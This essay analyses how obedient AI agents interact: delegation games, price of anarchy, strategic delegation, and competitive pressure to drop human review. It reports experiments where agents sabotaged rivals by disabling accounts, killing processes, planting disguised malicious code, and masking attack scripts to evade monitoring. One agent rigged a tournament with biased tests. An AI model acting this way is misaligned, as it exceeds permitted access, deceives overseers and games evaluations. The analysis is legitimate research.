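Anthropic saw something like this when it asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents all wrote programs that kept requesting a place, up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

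Speed also matters. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of *tightly coupled* systems after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where four failures that operators could easily have handled separately combined to melt much of the reactor core. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, says that processes in such a system can't be delayed, their steps must follow a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Coupling in Perrow's sense therefore depends partly on how much time and room there is to absorb a shock, as well as on how strongly one part affects another. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, while a university is complicated but loosely coupled, because someone can usually stand in for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

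Agents that react within milliseconds remove delays that used to give people time to respond. Hadfield and Koh cite the 2010 "Flash Crash," which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made it worse. Faster interaction also shortens the period in which people can ignore weak links. If heat moved between Simon's rooms 100 times faster, a room would lose 82% of its difference from the average temperature in under two hours instead of a week.

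Tight coupling may also shift control towards whoever is at the centre. *Accidents, Normal* argues that tightly coupled systems need centralised decisions, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But when small failures interact in unexpected ways, only the operators on the spot can understand them, so decisions also need to be made locally. The entry finds no clear way to meet both needs without redesigning the system, which would make it somewhat less efficient.

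Coupling could fall instead. Capable agents might find substitutes quickly when a supplier fails, and the availability of substitutes is a sign of loose coupling. People can also design systems to keep agents from interfering with each other. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once it had narrow routes for aircraft to follow and rules to keep them apart. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recommends building systems from modules so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the rest.

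Agents sometimes separate their work even when no one has designed the system that way. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a fantasy game together. The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted and they abandoned many of those changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got its changes accepted. All the games were bad, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether working separately made the product worse.

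For now, many agents have little to do with each other. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that few were deliberately connecting agents into larger systems, though agents serving different people in a company sometimes met by accident in shared documents, calendars and codebases. Agents will probably become more connected as they improve, because sharing and speed benefit whoever adopts them, while much of the benefit of slack goes to other people. Perrow gave some reason for optimism when he observed that nearly all systems that start out complex and tightly coupled become less so, but he also thought that the total number of risky systems had grown.

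### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic also tested agents that had to share something they couldn't divide. Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held a backend, the part of a program that runs on a server, written in Python. Anthropic told each agent to move the backend to a different language. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

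All the models quickly concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and they turned to sabotage. Agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust backend identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that its rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent disguised its attack script as a routine system monitor.

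Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended: one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out; all but one gave up; all three agreed to a truce; or the conflict never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end at all. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly resolved the conflict within two hours. But more capable models weren't always less aggressive. The Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, and in some of their runs, an agent won by force, undid what it had done and then agreed to a truce.

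The experiment is an imperfect test of what obedient agents do. No run could satisfy all three orders, because they contradicted each other, and a user who asks for a change of programming language presumably doesn't want malware. All three agents in a run were also copies of one model, with no real users behind them. The experiment does show how much the outcome depends on whether the work is separable. Any of the orders would have been harmless on its own, and all three agents could have finished if each had had its own copy of the backend.

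The truces came when agents stopped insisting on their orders. In many of them, the agents apologised in notes attached to the code, removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in, which handed the choice of language back to people. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a tournament to see which language performed best. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up what their users had asked for, though no user had agreed to the contest.

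## Strategic interdependence between perfectly obedient agents

When outcomes aren't separable, the best action for each agent can depend on what the others do. Game theorists call such situations *strategically interdependent*. For example, if two people want to meet, the best place for each to go is wherever the other goes. The two farms are a limiting case, because what Ben's agent does affects Anna's earnings but not her best choice. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) worked out how well people fare when their agents meet in such situations.

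### Two games with the same moves

A *delegation game* consists of two games with the same actions and outcomes, one for the agents and one for their principals. Each principal has exactly one agent, and only the agents act. Every agent and every principal has their own payoff for each outcome. A group's *welfare* is the average of its members' payoffs. The principals' *welfare regret* is the highest welfare they could have had minus the welfare they get.

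In Sourbut and colleagues' example, two self-driving cars each choose between route A, the autobahn, and route B, the beachfront. Route A is worth 6 and route B is worth 2. If both cars choose the same route, congestion reduces that value for each car by 3 on A or 2 on B.

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 3 / 3 | 6 / 2 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 2 / 6 | 0 / 0 |

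Suppose the passengers value the outcomes exactly as their cars do, so that the cars are obedient. If car 2 takes A, car 1 gets 3 from A and 2 from B. If car 2 takes B, car 1 gets 6 from A and 0 from B. Both cars therefore take A, and the average is 3. The average would be 4 if they took different routes.

This failure is milder than the one on the farms. If the cars split up, the passenger on the beachfront gets 2 instead of 3 and has good reason to object, so for a single trip the passengers would not both reject 3/3. They would both reject it if they could toss a coin for the autobahn, or take turns on a daily commute, because each would then average 4. But the car that loses the toss could still gain 1 by taking the autobahn anyway, so something has to make it comply.

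In Sourbut and colleagues' version, the passengers have different tastes from the cars. The passengers get 2 and 3 if both cars take the autobahn, but 4 and 6 if car 1 takes the beachfront and car 2 the autobahn. No other outcome has a higher average. Neither passenger could do better with a different route, whatever the other car did, so two obedient cars would produce this outcome without any coordination, even though the roads are the same as before.

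### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues separate four things that affect how well the principals do.

*Individual alignment* is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. Doubling all of someone's payoffs, or adding 10 to each, doesn't change what that person prefers. To remove such differences, the measure shifts each list of payoffs by a constant, such as its mean, and divides it by its overall size, m. If ûᵢ and uᵢ are the adjusted lists for principal i and agent i, then

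> IAᵢ = 1 − ½ m(ûᵢ − uᵢ).

This is 1 if the two have identical preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. In the version with different tastes, a simplified calculation gives 1/3 for car 1 and 5/6 for car 2.

*Individual capability* is how close an agent comes to the best available response to what the others are doing. If car 2 takes A, car 1 can get anything from 2 to 3. If car 1 then chooses its route with a coin toss, it gets 2.5 on average, a capability of ½.

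*Collective alignment* is how similar the agents' preferences are. The calculation compares each agent's adjusted payoffs with the group's and gives more weight to agents with more at stake. The result is 1 if all the agents want the same thing, and 1/3 for the two cars.

*Collective capability* is how much better the agents do together than selfish play would allow. If each agent is individually perfect, a score of 0 means they may do no better than in the worst Nash equilibrium, and 1 means they reach the highest average available. Two cars that managed an average of 3.5 would score ½. The score would be the same whether they did it by communicating, following a norm or obeying an institution, so it describes how well agents cooperate without explaining how they do it.

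Sourbut and colleagues prove that if you fix any three of these four measures, you can find a game in which the fourth takes any value you choose. Aligning every agent perfectly therefore does not guarantee any level of cooperation between them.

### How much obedient agents can lose

The principals can lose almost everything even if every agent is perfectly aligned and perfectly capable. Sourbut and colleagues prove this in Lemma 2 with an extreme prisoner's dilemma. For any small positive number x, each principal gets 1 − x/2 if both agents cooperate and x/2 if both defect. If only one agent defects, its principal gets 1 and the other principal gets 0.

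With x = 0.02, each principal gets 0.99 if both agents cooperate and 0.01 if both defect. Whatever the other agent does, defecting raises the payoff of an agent's own principal by 0.01 and lowers the other's by 0.99. Both obedient agents therefore defect, as they did on the farms. The average payoff falls from 0.99 to 0.01, a loss of 98% of the full range of payoffs, compared with 40% for Anna and Ben. The loss approaches 100% as x approaches 0.

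Having principals who want roughly the same thing may not help, as Sourbut and colleagues show in Lemma 4 using a game called the Traveller's Dilemma. In a version that fits their proof, an airline has lost two identical suitcases and asks each owner's agent to claim a whole number of euros from 1 to 100. If the claims match, the airline pays them in full. If they differ, it pays the lower claim plus €2 to the agent who made it, and the lower claim minus €1 to the other agent.

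The two owners' payments range from €0 to €101 but never differ by more than €3, so their interests are very close. Both want high claims. But if both agents claim €100, either can get €101 by claiming €99 instead. If both claim €99, either can get €100 by claiming €98, and the same incentive exists at every shared claim above €1. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim €1, which gives each owner just €1. As the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment and the share of welfare that the owners lose both approach 1.

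Two capable agents seem unlikely to follow this reasoning all the way down to €1, and the lemma only concerns agents that play the equilibrium. Some decision theorists would question the equilibrium even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. If two agents are similar enough, each can expect the other to choose as it does, which gives both a reason to cooperate. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that AI agents may often face opponents very like themselves. Whether agents will reason this way is a separate question from whether they obey.

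### What full alignment and capability deliver

If agents are perfectly capable, both individually and collectively, they achieve the highest possible average of their own payoffs. If each agent is also perfectly aligned with its principal, no Pareto improvement is possible for the principals. This is Proposition 3, and it rules out outcomes like the one on the farms.

Perfect cooperation between agents doesn't guarantee their principals the highest average profit. An aligned agent ranks outcomes as its principal does, but alignment doesn't determine how much weight the principal's gains get relative to other people's. Suppose Anna and Ben each have a perfectly aligned agent, but Anna's counts each unit of her profit as 2, while Ben's counts each unit of his as 1. If both agents pump lightly, their payoffs are 6 and 3, for a total of 9. If only Anna's agent pumps heavily, their payoffs are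 10 and 0, for a total of 10. Perfectly cooperative agents would therefore choose to give Anna a profit of 5 and Ben nothing, although light pumping would have given them 3 each. Ben would have earned 1 if the agents hadn't cooperated.

Another part of Proposition 3 excludes such cases. If every agent's payoffs are on the same scale relative to its principal's, the principals get their highest average too. Sourbut and colleagues leave open how those scales are set, but they suggest that the trade-offs might come from the principals' instructions or from exchange rates between goods, "whether or not they are fair".

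Their Theorem 1 deals with agents that fall short of perfection. It sets an upper limit on the principals' welfare regret:

> ŵ* − ŵ(σ) ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R(σ)

The left-hand side is the regret, which is the principals' highest possible average, ŵ*, minus the average they get when the agents play σ. The terms on the right are as follows.

- (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) covers misaligned agents. There are n principals, m̂ᵢ is how much principal i has at stake, and K is a constant that depends on how you measure the size of a list of payoffs.
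- w₀ − w_ε covers individual mistakes. It is the difference between the agents' average in the worst Nash equilibrium and their average in the worst outcome that agents of their limited capability might settle into.
- (1 − CC)(w* − w₀) covers failures to cooperate. It takes the gap between the agents' highest average and the worst Nash equilibrium, and multiplies it by the share of that gap that the agents may fail to close.
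- r* converts the agents' units into the principals'.
- R(σ) covers mismatched scales like those in the example with Anna and Ben. It disappears if the scales match or if all the agents want the same thing.

Small mistakes by agents can lead to much worse outcomes. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game in which perfect agents give everyone their favourite outcome, but slightly imperfect agents can get stuck close to the worst one.

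For perfectly obedient and individually capable agents on matching scales, the limit shrinks to (1 − CC)(w* − w₀). That is 1 − CC for the cars and 2(1 − CC) for the farms, or up to €20,000 per farm. Any remaining loss comes from a failure to cooperate. Because collective capability is defined by how much welfare the agents achieve, the theorem can help trace a loss to its source but can't predict whether a given pair of agents will suffer one.

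### The simulations

Sourbut and colleagues tested these limits on games with random payoffs, which they adjusted to produce the alignment they wanted. A program then found every combination of actions that fitted a chosen level of capability and averaged the principals' welfare over those combinations. In the main experiment, they varied one measure while holding the other three at 0.9. At each step, they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each.

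Welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment affected welfare more than capability did, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes and with the other measures set anywhere from 0 to 1, although the theoretical limits became looser. No AI agents played these games, so the simulations are mainly a check on the mathematics. Because the payoffs were random, the results also don't show how often real delegation resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

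The researchers then tried to estimate the four measures from a sample of outcomes, and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. To judge capability, you need to know what the agents could have achieved but didn't, and to have seen them act both alone and together. Hammond and colleagues criticized developers in 2025 for testing AI systems in isolation, and such tests can't reveal collective capability.

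### From welfare to control

Sourbut and colleagues use "control" for the relation between one principal and one agent, and they judge outcomes by welfare, so their theorems are only indirectly relevant to collective control.

In the equilibria of Lemmas 2 and 4, as on the farms, the principals almost certainly have a joint power they aren't exercising. A low average alone is much weaker evidence of unexercised joint power. For example, two passengers might discuss a single trip, fail to agree on who should take the beachfront, and decide that both may use the autobahn. They would give up some welfare, but they would have chosen the outcome.

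Proposition 3 doesn't guarantee control either. Many outcomes are usually Pareto optimal, and capable, aligned agents are only sure to reach some outcome of this kind. When Anna's agent counted her profit double, that choice of scale decided who got the water. If Anna and Ben had picked the scales together, they would have exercised some joint control. If a developer had picked them, or nobody had thought about them, the agents would have divided the water without either farmer having a say.

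### The price of anarchy

Lemma 2 puts no useful limit on how inefficient selfish play can be, but such a limit exists for some kinds of games. Computer scientists define the *price of anarchy* as the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium has the lowest possible total cost.

The standard example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who described it in 1920. Two roads lead from a suburb to a station. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes x hours if a fraction x of the drivers use it. If everyone has a navigation agent with orders to find the fastest route, all the agents choose the short road, because it never takes longer than the other one. Everyone then needs an hour. If only a fraction x took the short road, the average time would be

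> x · x + (1 − x) · 1.

The average travel time is lowest, at ¾ of an hour, when x is ½. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3. Splitting the traffic evenly would be a Pareto improvement, since half of the drivers would save 30 minutes and the rest would still take an hour.

*Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) explains that 4/3 is also the worst case for every road network, however large, if there are many small drivers and the time on each road has the form ax + b, so obedient navigation agents could add at most a third to the lowest possible travel time in such networks. The limit is higher if congestion builds up more steeply. With x¹⁰ instead of x on Pigou's short road, the price of anarchy is about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power rises. It can also reach 5/2 when each player controls a lot of traffic, even if travel times have the form ax + b. In Roughgarden's example,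 the best outcome is also an equilibrium, so agents could reach it if they weren't already stuck in the bad one.

Giving obedient agents more options can make every principal worse off. In Braess's paradox, drivers have two routes, each made up of a wide road that takes one hour and a narrow road that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it. The traffic splits evenly and everyone takes an hour and a half. Then someone builds a very fast link between the two routes, so that drivers can use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. Every agent uses the link, and everyone now takes two hours. Nobody can save time by going back to an old route alone. A more capable agent that discovers a new shortcut could have the same effect as the link.

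Real losses may be smaller than the worst case. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an estimated upper bound of between 1.11 and 1.22 on the price of anarchy in Singapore, so the true figure is probably lower.

Drivers could recover some of the loss by tolerating slightly slower routes. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, put ten copies of Pigou's roads end to end and send each driver along one long road and nine short ones. Every driver's route is only about 1% slower than the fastest one, yet the total travel time is 9% lower than in the Nash equilibrium. With costs of the form ax + b, a tolerance of 1% can raise or lower the total by about 10%, depending on the network and on where the drivers go. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who steers the drivers, which in practice might be the company that runs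 the navigation app.

All of this assumes that agents reach an equilibrium or come close to one, and they may not. According to *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that all receive the same warning avoid the emptier road, whereas people take it.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents into three kinds. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same objective fail to cooperate. In *conflict*, which they define broadly, agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that leaves room for a Pareto improvement. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

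Agents can fail to coordinate even when their interests don't conflict. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old language model, on the American rule that drivers move right for emergency vehicles, and another copy on an Indian convention of moving left. Both rules are good, but they are incompatible. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

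The farms are a case of conflict, and so is a harmless-sounding example from Hammond and colleagues, in which an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. People could always have done this themselves, but it was too much trouble. Once everyone has an obedient assistant that does it for them, nobody can get a table. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, have the same worry about assistants that are good at competing on their users' behalf.

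Hammond and colleagues describe some experimental evidence of conflict over shared resources. In a test called GovSim, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute, and even the most advanced of the 15 models sustained the resource in only 54% of runs. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But Hammond and colleagues expect greater general capability to help mainly with miscoordination. It could worsen conflict and collusion, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing their own side's interests. More specific training may work better. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for training agents that pursue their own objectives but maintain the group's welfare by punishing greedy players. In the terms of Sourbut and colleagues, this raises collective capability without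 changing anyone's objectives.

Collusion shows that collective capability can be harmful. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017 onwards. Profit margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. If the algorithms had learned to collude, as Hammond and colleagues think they had, they served the station owners well at the expense of drivers, who were not players in the pricing game.

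### Where obedience is enough

Some strategically interdependent situations turn out fine if agents simply obey. The clearest case is when all the principals have identical preferences and their agents can communicate. One agent can announce what it will do and the others can choose their actions to fit, since none of them has a reason to lie or deviate. A traffic light can coordinate agents that have no time to talk. The principals also control the outcome, because if their shared aim had been different, their agents would have coordinated on something else.

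Having identical preferences is a demanding condition. Two agents don't meet it if each wants the same prize for its own principal. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025) gives the hypothetical example of agents delivering medical aid after an earthquake on behalf of a charity, two governments and a logistics company. All four want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down.

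At the opposite extreme, one side's gain always equals the other side's loss. Obedient agents then can't produce a result that everyone would reject, because any change that helps one side hurts the other. The principals also gain nothing by acting together.

Between these extremes, the right prices can make obedience enough for a good collective outcome. Roughgarden shows that selfish drivers produce the lowest total travel time if each pays for the delay they cause to others. On Pigou's short road, this toll is worth x hours of a driver's time. When half of the drivers use the road, the journey takes half an hour and the toll is worth another half hour, so the short road is no more attractive than the long one and the traffic stays evenly split. The navigation agents don't have to cooperate or care about anyone but their owners. But somebody has to set and collect the toll, and whoever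 does controls how the traffic divides.

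## How competition changes the instructions principals give

In the cases so far, principals told their agents what they wanted, and any trouble came from what the agents then did to one another. Competition can also change the instructions. A principal with competitors may do better by telling its agent to pursue something the principal doesn't want, or to stop asking for approval.

### Owners who tell their managers to value sales

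The economist John Vickers showed in 1985 that an owner who cares only about profit can gain by hiring a manager who cares about something else. This is called *strategic delegation*. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Fershtman and Judd worked out which incentives competing owners would give their managers.

Suppose two firms make the same product. The price is a minus their total output, each unit costs c to make, and a − c = 30. If the firms make q₁ and q₂ units, firm 1 earns

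> (30 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁.

An owner who runs firm 1 herself will make (30 − q₂)/2 units, the most profitable output when firm 2 makes q₂. If both owners do this, each makes 10 units at a profit of 10 per unit, and earns 100.

Now suppose each owner hires an obedient manager and publicly tells him to count every unit sold as worth an extra s, on top of the profit. Manager 1 then behaves as if his costs were lower by s₁, and the firms settle at

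> q₁ = (30 + 2s₁ − s₂)/3,

and likewise for firm 2. Owner 1's best choice of s₁ is (30 − s₂)/4, so the only pair of orders from which neither owner wants to deviate is s₁ = s₂ = 6. The table shows the owners' profits if each can choose only between this order and plain profit.

| | Owner 2 orders plain profit | Owner 2 adds 6 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 orders plain profit** | 100 / 100 | 64 / 112 |
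| **Owner 1 adds 6 per unit** | 112 / 64 | 72 / 72 |

If only owner 1 adds the 6, her manager makes 14 units and the other firm cuts back to 8. If both owners add it, each firm makes 12 units and earns 72. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but now it is between the owners when they write the orders. Either owner could still order plain profit, but she would then earn 64 instead of 72.

The order works only if it is hard to take back. When both firms make 12 units, either owner would rather make 9 and earn 81. But if she could quietly overrule her manager, the rival would have no reason to take the manager's orders seriously and cut back. A secret order would be useless too, because the rival couldn't respond to it. The owner gains her advantage by giving up the chance to correct her manager later. AI agents could make this kind of commitment easier, if rivals can inspect an agent's instructions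 and trust that nobody will change them.

Buyers gain more than the owners lose. Total output rises from 20 to 24 and the price falls by 4, so buyers gain 88 while the owners together lose 56. The owners would do best if they each made 7.5 units and earned 112.50, but that would be a cartel, and competition law exists largely to prevent that kind of joint control.

The result also reverses if firms compete on price. Suppose the two products differ a little, each firm chooses a margin m over its unit cost, and firm 1 sells 33 − 2m₁ + m₂ units, with the same formula reversed for firm 2. If the owners run the firms themselves, each chooses a margin of 11, sells 22 units and earns 242. If they instruct managers instead, each tells hers to treat every unit sold as costing an extra 1.50. Each manager then chooses a margin of 12 and sells 21 units, and each owner earns 252. The owners gain because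 a manager who is less keen on sales charges more, and the rival responds by charging more too. When firms compete on quantity, an order to sell more makes the rival produce less, so each owner is tempted to give one. This time the owners' gain comes from buyers, who pay higher prices even though the owners never made an agreement.

Rivalry therefore distorts orders in both cases, but whether the principals suffer depends on how their rivals respond and on what the principals know. Fershtman and Judd found that orders stay closer to maximizing profit when owners are unsure of their costs, and move further from it when the two firms' costs rise and fall together. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini found that if managers bargain with owners over their contracts, the owners may end up ordering them simply to maximize profit, which removes the dilemma. An AI agent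 that accepts whatever its principal orders wouldn't bargain, so its principal couldn't avoid the dilemma this way.

### The production web

Critch (2021) imagines a much worse outcome in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies buy software that automates management, and those that don't buy it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with each other faster than any human-run firm can, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. People get cheap goods and generous severance pay. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it, and by the time they are sure, nobody can stop the factories. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

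Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too, and countries with strict rules have to relax them or fall behind. Every version ends the same way because the pressure to produce continues no matter who takes which step. He concludes that aligning or shutting down one company would not be enough.

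Critch's first version of the story tells us little about obedient agents, because the companies' real objectives in it are opaque products of their training. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected to this in the comments, asking why a company would maximise production if its systems were aligned with its shareholders.

Critch replied with a version in which the agent obeys. A board has an automated chief executive that meets with it regularly to learn what it wants. The meetings slow the company down, and its rivals have stopped holding them. The chief executive warns that without the meetings its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead without them. Every board wishes the others would resume their meetings, but the boards fail to agree to do so, and competition law makes agreement harder. Like the owners in the sales example,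 each board gains an advantage by giving up some of its ability to correct its agent.

Christiano asked which decision by an aligned chief executive would go against the shareholders. He argued that even an executive that had to invest nearly everything to keep up could accumulate resources as its rivals do and still let the shareholders decide how to use them. It would also have strong reason to tell the board where things were heading, since the outcome would be a disaster for the company's owners too. If it kept the board happy on each decision while drifting away from what the board really wanted, Christiano would call it misaligned.

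This dispute is partly about what "alignment" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding 99.99% aligned up to aligned, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Christiano accepts that alignment comes in degrees but thinks the drift in the story is too large to count as a small imperfection.

By the definition of individual control, a board that cancels its meetings still controls its chief executive if the executive would act differently once the board wanted something different. If the board's new wishes no longer reach the executive, the board has lost control of its own agent, and that explains the failure without a fallacy of composition. Critch's example is still a problem for anyone who relies on obedience, because the board loses control by giving an order that the agent obeys.

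Critch also suggested that the production-maximising parts of rival societies would cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves do. Christiano asked for an example, arguing that American widget makers would lose money and shrink if they gave their know-how to Chinese ones, and would be doing what Americans wanted anyway if they sold it for what it was worth. Critch answered that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained, but aligned firms would make that deal too. Christiano seems to have the better argument on this point.

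Another participant, Carl Shulman, doubted that governments would let the events in the story play out. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for about 40% of the world economy, and he thought AI and computing were even more concentrated. He argued that these powers already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction, and that they would hear about the danger in time if their AI advisers were honest. Critch estimated a 10% or greater chance that humans will go extinct this century through a race to the bottom between two or more cultures. Shulman agreed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

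### What it costs to keep humans involved

Christiano's main argument was an estimate of how much your share of the economy shrinks if you save less than others. If the world saves 99% of its income on average and you save 95%, he estimated that your share will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, your share falls by only 31%. He added that taxes usually transfer much more than that from people who save a lot to people who save little.

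The same calculation works for any cost that slows growth. If keeping humans involved reduces a firm's growth rate by a fraction t, then by the time its rivals have grown G-fold, its size relative to theirs is

> G^(−t).

| Reduction in growth rate | Rivals grow 10-fold | Rivals grow 100-fold | Rivals grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 4% | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
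| 50% | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

An ongoing competitive disadvantage compounds, but a small one takes a very long time to matter. A one-time delay doesn't compound, so a firm that spends a month testing a new system and then grows as fast as everyone else stays a month behind. Its relative size stays the same unless everyone's growth speeds up.

Which row of the table applies depends on what the humans are doing. Feeding them and paying them dividends may cost little in a very rich economy, and this is the cost Christiano had in mind. Having them approve every decision slows the company down, and the relative slowdown grows as agents get faster. If an agent needs an hour for a task and a person needs an hour to check it, review halves the speed. If the agent gets the task down to a minute and the check still takes an hour, a company with review takes 61 times as long as one without it, even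 though the review is no stricter than before.

Software companies already have this problem. In *Agentic Code Review*, the engineer Osmani (2026) explains that reviewers could easily keep up when senior engineers read code faster than junior engineers wrote it. Now an agent can write a thousand lines faster than he can read a paragraph. He uses AI to sort through proposed changes to his own projects, which reduces the work of review but means he relies on an agent to tell him where to look.

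Critch and Christiano can therefore both be right about how much human control slows a company down. A board that sets the company's aims and occasionally changes them loses very little speed, while competition might force a board that approves every deal to stop doing so. If agents stay faithful without that close supervision, owners can keep setting the aims and still compete. If agents need frequent correction to stay faithful, competition pushes owners towards agents they can't fully trust, and better alignment of individual agents would relieve the pressure.

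How much a firm loses by being slow also depends on the market. In some kinds of trading, the second-fastest firm gets nothing, and being 1% slower can be as bad as being 50% slower. In other markets, a large company can stay inefficient for years, and customers may avoid a company that has no people in charge. One reader of Critch's post complained that Critch ignores these differences in his stories and assumes that a big part of the economy always adopts whatever is most efficient.

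### Evidence from companies and AI laboratories

Recent survey evidence is mixed. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys by the news site VentureBeat of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% of respondents said that they already let agents make some changes to live systems after automated tests but without human review, or were working to allow this within a year, down from 75% in July. More than half were therefore giving up some human review or preparing to, but we would not expect the share to fall if competition left them no choice. Two surveys a month apart are weak evidence of a trend, though, and the figures don't show how much of the interest in removing review came from competition rather than from a wish to save money.

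Counting human reviewers can also overstate how much control they have. Critch's post describes a fictional war between two countries that deter each other with systems that detect attacks. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, and a malfunction kills everyone. In the other, people stand between the detector and the weapons, but they have public orders to retaliate whenever it reports an attack, so a false report also kills everyone. Deterrence requires each side to bind itself in advance, much as the owners did with their managers. The story isn't evidence of what real armed forces do, but it shows how rivalry can keep a human in place while removing that person's discretion.

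The best-documented case among AI laboratories is about safety promises rather than orders to agents. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that implied it would pause development if it couldn't keep its models' risks acceptably low. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME much the same, and that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

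This is close to what Critch described, with some important differences. Anthropic changed its promise because of competition it expected, and acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it also gave two other reasons. It was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, although Anthropic had been able to put the earlier ones in place on its own.

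In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk. The old policy already allowed weaker safeguards if competitors didn't match them, and Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely even before the change. They still think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

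The new policy makes some promises depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until it can too, and will at least match their precautions. An owner in the sales example could similarly offer to order plain profit if her rival verifiably did the same, which would turn 72 each into 100 each. But if even one competitor lacks strong safeguards and Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, neither promise applies, though the company says it would still strongly consider a pause.

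AI laboratories have sometimes held back without any such assurance. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive said the company had delayed its first Claude model by about six months, partly because it was unsure about safety and partly because it didn't want to start a race. Anthropic was free to wait, but OpenAI released ChatGPT shortly afterward and the race started anyway.

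Some AI lab employees want a different collective outcome from the one their employers are producing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI staff who signed a petition on pacing AI development. One of them, Leo Gao, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Critch's boards would say the same, but employees can't order their company to slow down, and Axios describes enormous economic and geopolitical stakes that weigh against doing so.

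## Many controllers who each see only part of the system

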